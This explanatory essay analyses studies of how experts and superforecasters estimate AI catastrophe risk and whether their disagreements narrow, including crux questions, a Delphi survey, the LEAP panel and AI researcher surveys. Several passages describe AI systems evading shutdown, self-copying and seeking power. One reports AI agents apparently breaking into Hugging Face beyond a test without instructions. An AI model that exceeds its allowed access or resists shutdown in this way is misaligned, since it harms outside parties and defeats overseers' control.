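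Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top cruxes don't overlap, apart from the importance both gave to their own peers. This conclusion may slightly overstate the difference. They rank questions by the absolute amount of information each provides, but when questions are ranked by share of the maximum, the one about AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown comes second for the skeptics. The skeptics' ranking is also unstable. When the organisers repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the original answers, the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

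Group medians can also hide cruxes that matter to only a few people. When Rosenberg and colleagues chose the best crux for each person, that crux scored 9.5% of the maximum for the median skeptic and 5.3% for the median concerned participant. So at least half the skeptics had a fairly informative crux, though not necessarily the same one.

Six questions, some of them on popular topics, had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030. Many participants saw little connection between growth and the risk, and some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast before. Other questions may have mattered little because they were poorly worded. For example, both groups cared whether AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves, but not whether researchers would publish four examples of such behavior.

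Much faster growth mattered more, though participants disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, five of the concerned participants would become more worried and six less worried. One of them, whom the researchers call Vincent, put the risk at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that an AI powerful enough to transform the economy could also be powerful enough to destroy humanity. Another, Stella, put it at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without it. She noted that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth on this scale would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

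### When an answer would bring two people together

Two people can learn a lot from an event without moving closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer to a crux is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. VOD is positive for convergent cruxes and negative for divergent ones, whose answers are expected to increase the disagreement.

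The researchers measure disagreement by how much each person's forecasting score would gain from adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. The two gains add up to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so the measure combines two common ways of comparing estimates. To find the expected disagreement, the researchers weight the event's two possible outcomes using a compromise between the two people's forecasts, the geometric mean of their odds.

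The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The pair with the median result was Yael, who was concerned about AI risk, and Blake, a skeptic.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
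| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 | 5.00 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 | 4.81 |

Yael put the chance that evaluators would find these abilities at 31.5% and Blake put it at 15%, which gives a compromise of about 22%. Learning the answer would shrink their disagreement only slightly on every measure. The average reduction is 5.35% on the combined measure, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Averaging the two gaps in points directly gives about 21.7, and the gap in log-odds would shrink by less than 2%.

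If evaluators found these abilities, Yael and Blake would move further apart. The crux is convergent because evaluators probably won't find them, which would reassure Yael. But a consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to fall on average, so by Yael's probabilities the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so he would expect the gap to shrink to about 20.9 points. The expected convergence in percentage points therefore comes almost entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. If Blake is right about that, Yael will probably end up a little closer to him.

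The median skeptic would have put the risk at 1% after such a finding, although an appendix to the report gives 0.25%. Two skeptics would have put it at 5%, one of them up from 0.02%. The question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, counting both its short and long versions. The concerned group's median probability for the finding was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%. If the concerned group's forecasts are right, the skeptics can expect to learn over a hundred times as much from this question as they thought.

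The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of the five alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median pair for this question was Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley would have lowered the estimate to 15% if this happened and raised it to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire's estimate would not have changed in either case.

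Riley put the chance that the researchers would become less worried at 20%, and Claire put it at 1%. The compromise between the two is about 5%, so in the calculation Riley is very likely to become more worried. On the combined measure, the disagreement grows by 10.33%. Here too, Riley's own probabilities imply no average change in the gap. The question is divergent because Claire thinks the news that would reassure Riley is even less likely than Riley thinks it is.

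Claire's figure is also questionable. The only participant who started with an estimate that low later called it a typing error and raised it to 0.0001%. The correction barely changes the gap in percentage points, but it greatly changes the gap in log-odds, which the combined measure also uses.

### Why people would follow their own side

If at least three of the five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Nate Soares) had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would have fallen from 25% to 6%. Of the nine skeptics who answered, seven wouldn't have changed their estimates and two would have lowered them. But if the median tournament superforecaster's estimate had risen from 0.38% to at least 5%, the median skeptic's estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1%.

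Conformity could explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take their peers' change of mind as a sign of important new information.

The size of the expected changes gives some support to the second explanation. A concerned participant who copied the researchers would have halved their estimate to 12.5%. The median participant predicted a drop to 6%, which suggests that they were imagining a reason for the researchers' change of mind, such as a breakthrough in alignment. But participants were predicting their own reactions, and few people would predict giving in to social pressure.

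During the project, one skeptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher, and cited the wisdom of crowds. That could be conformity or a sensible use of other people's knowledge. Researchers could try to separate the two by first showing people the evidence that had changed their peers' minds, then telling them that their peers had changed their minds. If the second step moved their forecasts further, conformity would become more plausible, though they might also be trusting their peers to interpret the evidence better.

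Rosenberg and colleagues also infer that each group trusts people like its own members much more than people like its opponents. That is probably true, but these two questions make the difference look larger than it is. One has alignment researchers becoming less worried and the other has superforecasters becoming more worried, so each group was asked about opposing experts moving towards its own view. A skeptic at 0.1% has little reason to change their estimate when a worried researcher goes from 40% to 20%, and may just think the researcher is correcting a mistake. It would have been more revealing to ask how skeptics would react if alignment researchers became even more worried, or how concerned participants would react if superforecasters became even less worried.

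Gus, one of the skeptics, saw no obvious reason to follow the researchers if they changed their minds, because they seemed to think very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far. He added that it would depend on their reasons for changing.

The superforecaster question is also circular, because most of the skeptics were superforecasters and so were partly forecasting their own group's opinions. If most superforecasters waited for the median to rise before raising their own estimates, the median would never rise. Participants also found this question hard to answer consistently, and the organisers had to discard four sets of answers to it, more than for any other question.

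### Where five of the cruxes stand

The cruxes have deadlines in 2030, so none can have resolved as "no" by late 2026. Most could resolve as "yes" before their deadlines, but people could easily disagree about whether an event met the conditions. The table gives the median forecasts from 2023 for five of the cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics |
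|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
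| The median tournament superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

The first crux requires METR or a similar group to conclude that AI has all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. The third ability, evading shutdown, leaves the most room for argument. It could mean starting new copies on rented computers, or hiding copies in well-protected systems while people search for them, which is far harder. One skeptic thought AI might meet the conditions in an underwhelming way. Another suspected that safety organisations would have an incentive to announce that it had.

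The mathematics question covers the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. To count, a proof must be correct and solve the whole problem, and a panel must agree that AI supplied the key pieces. The skeptics gave this a higher chance than the concerned group did, and neither group expected to learn much from it. Such a proof would be evidence of ability, but the two groups already agreed that AI would become very capable.

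For the testing question, only regulation by the US government counts, not voluntary promises by companies. The groups had very different expectations, but the answer would not have changed either group's median estimate. A law could make AI safer, but its passage could also mean that something alarming had happened. Participants apparently considered both effects, so their forecasts don't show whether they thought testing would help.

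The superforecaster question is certainly still open, because it depends on a survey in 2030.

The remaining crux resolves "yes" if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it has shown "power-seeking behaviour", such as hacking on its own initiative. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without instructions, they probably met the behaviour condition. Whether the crux has resolved then depends on what counts as disabling the system. Stopping one test, or adding restrictions to a model that stays in use, arguably would not count. Even an undisputed "yes" would have raised the median skeptic's estimate only to 0.2%.

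### Two ways to read the Hugging Face incident

The 2023 arguments suggest how each side could interpret the break-in. Vincent had argued that an AI could wipe out humanity while still being worse than people at many things. It might only need to be exceptionally good at finding unknown software flaws and able to copy itself. Someone who agrees with him can see the incident as an early form of this danger, since AI agents attacked a company outside the test.

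James, a skeptic, had compared people to an immune system. He expected a harmful AI incident to make them strengthen their defences, so an incident alone wasn't enough to raise his forecast. Someone who shares his view would want to know how companies and governments responded to the break-in. If they tightened their controls, the incident could be reassuring, because it exposed a weakness while the damage was still limited.

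Some worried people could also find an incident like this reassuring. Ume, a concerned participant, would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3% if evaluators had found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Ume thought a dangerous system clever enough to do this would probably hide its abilities, so one that demonstrated them openly would probably be on our side. This argument doesn't apply easily to the Hugging Face incident, where the agents attacked a real company instead of just demonstrating their abilities.

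The setting of the incident is another source of disagreement. Before the project ended, Blake distinguished between what an AI does when evaluators put it under pressure and what it does unprompted in the outside world. The Hugging Face incident had elements of both, since the agents were taking part in a test but attacked a real company. A skeptic can blame the design of the test, while a worried expert can point out that the agents didn't stay inside it.

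Both readings can be reasonable, as in the earlier example of Anna and Ben, but they lead to different predictions. If people learn from such incidents quickly enough, later ones should become rarer or easier to contain as AI improves. Otherwise, they should become more serious.

Gowers has publicly linked a change in his view to the break-in, but he had also been reading the arguments for concern, so his account can't show how much of the change was due to the break-in.

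Outsiders can't tell whether real events have changed the estimates of any of the 22 participants, because Rosenberg and colleagues published the participants' answers under aliases. The researchers could find out by asking the participants again. They have a record of how each person expected to react to AI that evades shutdown or seeks power, so they could also check whether people respond to real events as they predicted.

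## An anonymous survey of 272 experts in three rounds

The 2022 tournament and the 2023 project asked people to argue with each other. In a Delphi study, experts instead answer alone, see everyone else's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The researchers don't report whether the experts' estimates moved closer together over the three rounds.

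### How the Delphi method works

The organisers of a Delphi study send every expert the same questions and ask for reasons as well as answers. They remove the names from the replies and send everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons. Each expert can then keep or change their answer. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method early in the Cold War. In a test that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2, but nobody ever found out whether the final answers were accurate.

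Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to status. In a meeting, a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous professor, and someone who has defended an estimate out loud may be embarrassed to abandon it. The rounds also let people who misunderstood a question correct their answers, which removes disagreement caused only by the misunderstanding.

Anonymity doesn't remove all pressure to conform. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people judging the lengths of lines still sometimes followed a wrong majority when they answered anonymously, though less often than face to face. An expert who answers anonymously has little reason to fear embarrassment, but can still see that they answered 60% when almost everyone else answered below 10%.

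### How the study asked about 24 risks

To qualify, people needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through invitations, recommendations and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose responses to invitations could be tracked, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People worried about AI may have been more willing to accept. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Most of the experts were later named as co-authors of the paper, but their published answers are anonymous.

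Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 people rated environmental harm and up to 163 rated the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

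The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the last two, experts saw other experts' comments, an AI-written summary of those comments, and charts of the group's answers. The examples in the paper's supplement suggest that experts saw each other's severity ratings only in the third round. If so, they had only one chance to revise their own ratings after seeing the group's.

### What the experts estimated

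The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming no new safeguards. The intervals describe the uncertainty about the panel's average.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
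| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With cost-effective safeguards, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and fell below 5% for none. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary for the public, describes the 10% as a probability that the risks themselves "carry". In the paper, Saeri and colleagues more carefully describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe.

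Combining the 18 figures into one requires knowing how the risks are connected. If each catastrophe had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if they were all independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. The risks aren't independent, since an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from all 24. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

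This apparent strong disagreement can arise even among people who almost agree. The four most severe risks had average ratings between 3.47 and 3.49 out of 5. When the options are that close, a slight difference of opinion is enough to change someone's top three.

### Why these figures say little about extinction

IDM's article on the study also mentioned that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate close to 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. The tournament experts and the Delphi panel were estimating very different events, so the panel's figure of 21.5% does not mean it was about seven times as worried.

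One Delphi expert pointed out that, under the survey's definition, it would be a catastrophe if AI put a million software engineers earning $100,000 out of work for a year, even in a flourishing society. The tournament's lesser category, also called catastrophe, required about 800 million deaths. One person could therefore give 20% to the Delphi question and 0.1% to a catastrophe of that size by 2030 without contradiction.

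Extinction would also count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, so an expert who gives a risk a 20% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 can't consistently give it more than a 20% chance of causing extinction by then. We can't tell from this answer how far below 20% the expert would put extinction by 2030, and the answer sets no limit for 2100.

Some answers may have depended more on how experts read the question than on what they expected to happen. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, experts put the threshold for catastrophe at $20 billion a year, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and claimed that losses involving AI already exceeded it. An expert who pictured a single $100 billion disaster could accept the same facts and give a much lower estimate. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without AI.

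The averages differ too, since the Delphi figures are means and the tournament's are medians.

### Disagreement between experts and doubt within one answer

An average of 20% doesn't show whether experts agree. On a panel of ten, everyone might give 20%, or two might be certain that a catastrophe is coming and eight certain that it isn't. A chart of the average would look the same in both cases, even though the first panel is unsure but unanimous and the second is split between people who have no doubt.

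The 21.5% is an average of the experts' probabilities, not a share of the panel, because experts spread their points over all five levels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, a web page for exploring the results, incorrectly described its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic".

The published intervals allow a rough estimate of how far the experts disagreed. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 percentage points wide. A 95% interval usually spans about four standard errors, so one standard error is about 2.4 points. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of experts who rated the risk gives the standard deviation of their answers. Of the 272 experts, 120 said they knew about this risk. If about 100 of them rated it, the standard deviation was around 24 points. Since the average was 21.5% and no answers were below zero, some experts must have answered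 above 40%, and many probably answered close to zero.

This estimate also lets us separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own doubt. If p is one expert's probability and m is the panel's average, the panel's total uncertainty can be measured as m(1−m), which equals the average of p(1−p) across the experts plus the variance of p between them. Here the total is 0.215 × 0.785, or 0.169, and the variance between experts is 0.24², or about 0.058. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly a third of the panel's uncertainty, and individual doubt for the rest. If every expert had moved to 21.5%, the disagreement would have vanished, but the panel's total uncertainty about whether a catastrophe was coming would have stayed the same.

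### What happened between the rounds

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues don't report how many experts revised their ratings, in which direction, or whether the spread grew or shrank. The study therefore shows what a large panel thought in late 2025, but it can't yet show whether reading each other's reasons narrowed the panel's disagreement.

The researchers have made their data public, so others may be able to work this out by comparing the first and last answers of the people who stayed to the end. The study also had no comparison group, and AI news continued between rounds. OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates realistic videos, at the end of September 2025, and one expert cited it when explaining which risks were most worrying.

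In their comments, experts described different reactions to the group. One agreed with the others and raised a rating of schools' vulnerability from minimal to high. Another decided that the panel was underestimating the danger of relying too much on AI and moved further from the panel's view. A third still rated regulators as minimally responsible for addressing fraud, arguing that blaming them for AI risks was like blaming judges for crime. The researchers selected comments partly for clarity and variety, so the comments are not evidence of how common each reaction was.

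The paper does measure final agreement on two other questions, who is vulnerable to each risk and who should address it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and over 60% chose the median itself. They set no such threshold for severity. For vulnerability, 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but part of the difference comes from the scale. Because 5 is the highest score, a median of 5 means that about half the experts or more chose it, whereas a median of 3 can come from answers scattered across the whole scale.

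### What agreement could have shown

If the data show that the experts' estimates converged, the experts may have persuaded each other, drifted towards the middle of the chart, or realised that they had misread the question. They saw the chart and the comments together, so the convergence alone couldn't show which of these had happened.

A chart of the group's answers can by itself change how people answer. In a Delphi study about the goals of an American school of education, published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant gave participants false feedback showing that a proposal they had rated below average was popular. The participants then rated it above average.

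In 1996 Gene Rowe and George Wright compared forecasters who saw other people's reasons, forecasters who saw only a statistical summary, and forecasters who answered again without either. Those who saw reasons were the least likely to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. Strong convergence in a Delphi study may therefore come more from seeing the group's average than from reading its arguments, and a small shift may be a better sign that people weighed what they read.

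Following the average can make sense, since the average of many independent guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual ones. It works best when the people who know least move furthest, but nobody can check who knows least about AI catastrophes. If worried people were more likely to join the panel, experts who followed its average would have become too worried.

The design may also have discouraged experts from changing their answers. The later questionnaires came filled in with their previous answers, so an expert in a hurry could leave them as they were. An unchanged rating could come from an expert who had read the other side's reasons and rejected them, or from one who had never read them.

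A future study could separate these effects by randomly assigning experts to see only the chart, only the comments, both or neither. If the experts who saw only the chart converged as much as those who saw both, the comments probably added little.

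## Repeated forecasts as new evidence arrives

AI changed a great deal between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and people who follow the subject saw much the same news. Over those months, a panel of experts and superforecasters moved closer together on how much AI will change society, and by the end they gave similar dates for general AI. They still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe, which the median expert put about twice as high as the median superforecaster did.

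### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute sends them new questions about once a month and asks for probabilities and written reasons. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

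LEAP comes closer than the tournament or the 2023 project to testing how evidence alone affects forecasts, because its panelists don't have to debate anyone. The test is imperfect because the institute publishes the results of each survey, so panelists can look up what the others said. LEAP also has no comparison group, and it's hard to see how it could have one, since nobody can keep AI experts away from news about AI.

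### How the same people changed their forecasts

In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question nine months later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from the institute, compares the answers of people who took both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

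| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The same people answered both times, so a change in the panel's membership can't explain this. Superforecasters moved nearly twice as far as experts, which makes sense if they had more to correct. The institute scored the 2022 tournament's first forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than experts had.

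The public's forecasts hardly changed, and their distance from the experts' forecasts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. News can narrow disagreement only if people notice it and think it matters, and most members of the public presumably follow AI less closely than experts do.

Individual forecasts also moved a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. Over the nine months, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a level, concluding that AI would matter much less than they had thought. Some of this movement may be noise, since people often give different answers when asked the same difficult question twice.

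A high level on the scale can be good or bad. Two panelists could both choose level 9, one expecting the end of most diseases and the other a disaster. On the panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### Similar dates for general AI

In the same survey, the institute asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

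| Forecast from April and May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

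Task length means the time a human expert would need to complete a task, as METR measures it. On both dated milestones, the superforecasters expected progress slightly sooner than the experts did, contrary to what the 2022 results alone would have suggested.

The AGI dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gives that an 80% chance, and who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it does arrive this century, puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. The question also asks what panelists will say, which may differ from what will happen. After the institute published *Introducing LEAP*, commenters pointed out that it had misinterpreted an earlier question of this kind by treating a forecast of other people's opinions as a forecast of events, and the institute corrected its report.

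Individual experts can disagree widely even when medians are close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it at most 30%. Those two figures are 2.3 apart in log-odds, a larger gap than the one between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2100.

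Experts and superforecasters can agree and still be wrong, and their shared forecast for the end of the year may well have been too low. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success, up from a record of an hour and a half when the survey opened. AI had covered most of the distance to the panel's forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

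### Whether the gap over catastrophe has closed

In its next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The 2022 tournament used almost the same definition, so the medians are worth comparing. Insider.gr reports the 2026 figures for both groups.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Ratio, 2022 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Ratio, 2026 |
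|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
| By 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| By 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |

The gap for 2100 shrank on every measure, from 9.9 percentage points to 2.6 and from 1.84 to 0.76 in log-odds. This does not necessarily mean that four years of evidence brought the two sides most of the way together.

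But nearly all of the narrowing for 2100 comes from the experts' figure, and LEAP and the tournament surveyed different experts. The tournament's AI experts came disproportionately from circles that already worried about existential risk, while LEAP's include many economists and policy researchers. LEAP's experts are also less pessimistic about disasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 as 10%, half of what the tournament's experts gave. Reassuring evidence about AI would not obviously explain such a large drop in the risk from all causes, so the change in who was asked seems the more likely explanation.

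The gap over catastrophe hasn't closed, and it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the apparent narrowing is real. The survey didn't cover extinction, on which the tournament's groups were even further apart in relative terms.

All of these answers also predate the July break-in at Hugging Face. In September the institute asked four AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, for similar forecasts. Their median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure. The summer's events may explain some of this difference. The models' individual answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, even though they had access to much the same public information.

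### The surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, the last of which was published in September 2026. The question about the worst outcomes is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). It sets no date and covers a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. A respondent could therefore consistently answer 10% here and give a much lower answer to the LEAP question, which requires hundreds of millions of deaths.

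In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median doubled while the mean rose only slightly, which can happen when people prefer round numbers and a few of them change their answers. For example, if 51% of respondents answer 5% and the rest answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two in every hundred respondents move from 5% to 10%.

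The share of worried researchers also shows no large change in either direction. In the 2022 round, 56% of those who answered one version of the question put the risk at 10% or more. For 2023, IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% put the risk above 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024 the figure was 51% at 10% or more across three versions, according to Portfolio. These shares aren't strictly comparable, partly because so many people answer exactly 10%.

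The essayist Richard Hanania gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%. Portfolio's account fits this, since 26% of respondents answered 25% or more. Half of the researchers therefore answered between 1% and 25%, a range of 24 percentage points or 3.5 in log-odds. Hanania says the 2022 answers ran from 0.1% to 100%, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The disagreement was very wide in both years, and there is no good sign that it shrank.

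The 2023 and 2024 figures for the share of highly worried researchers probably come from different questions, so they may not show a real increase. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 one researcher in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes "in the range of human extinction", compared with the 26% who did so in 2024. The 2023 mean of 16.2% would be hard to reach if only a tenth of the answers were that high.

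Expectations about capabilities changed much more. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date moved 17 years closer in two years, and about half of the researchers still gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. The dates depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2098.

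### Why successive samples can't show changes of mind

In late 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Many researchers may have changed their minds in between, but the surveys used different questions and samples, so their results could differ even if no one's views had changed.

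Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 400 of them are worried. Two years later, 200 of the unworried have taken jobs where they no longer publish, so a survey of authors can't reach them. Now 400 of the 800 it can reach are worried, and the share has risen from 40% to 50% without anyone revising an estimate. The share could also fall this way if worried researchers left.

*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts has kept the wording of its questions almost constant, which removes one source of false change in the forecasts. But AI Impacts couldn't keep the same group of respondents. It invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, which made the sample about four times as large. In the 2024 round it wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed the answers of 1,580 people. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading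 AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts samples.

Stable results can also hide changes in individual views. If a hundred researchers become more worried and a hundred others become less worried by the same amount, a comparison of two samples may show no change. LEAP's follow-up of the same people found this kind of movement. More than a quarter of participants shifted by over a level on Silver's scale, while the experts' average rose by a fifth of a level.

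### Forecasters who publish their reasons

If a panel records only numbers, readers can see that someone changed a forecast but not why. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes revised forecast dates and explains each revision.

Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model used METR's task lengths to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need. If task lengths rise faster than expected as compute grows, the estimated requirement falls and the forecast date moves earlier.

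Published models make disagreements easier to locate. A critic may accept METR's measurements but deny that its test tasks resemble the work of a real software team. That critic would not change their forecast after a striking new result, and both sides would know which step they disputed. The models at least make visible the kind of assumption that divided Anna and Ben in the earlier example.

The group can also learn something without changing its estimate much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier, but that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them. A survey that recorded only medians would have missed this increase in confidence.

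By November the forecast had moved again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the next update, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress speeds up dramatically. The words "after all" suggest that the group had moved away from 2027 and then come back. One would expect a consistent forecaster to revise in both directions. But these revisions come from a few people who work closely together, and they concern when powerful AI will arrive, so someone could accept all of them and still think people will keep it under control.

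### Agreement on capabilities and agreement on danger

Even if LEAP's experts agreed completely about how fast AI will improve, most of their disagreement about catastrophe would probably remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how their estimates depend on the speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or outperforms the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

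| Median expert's estimate of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about speed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

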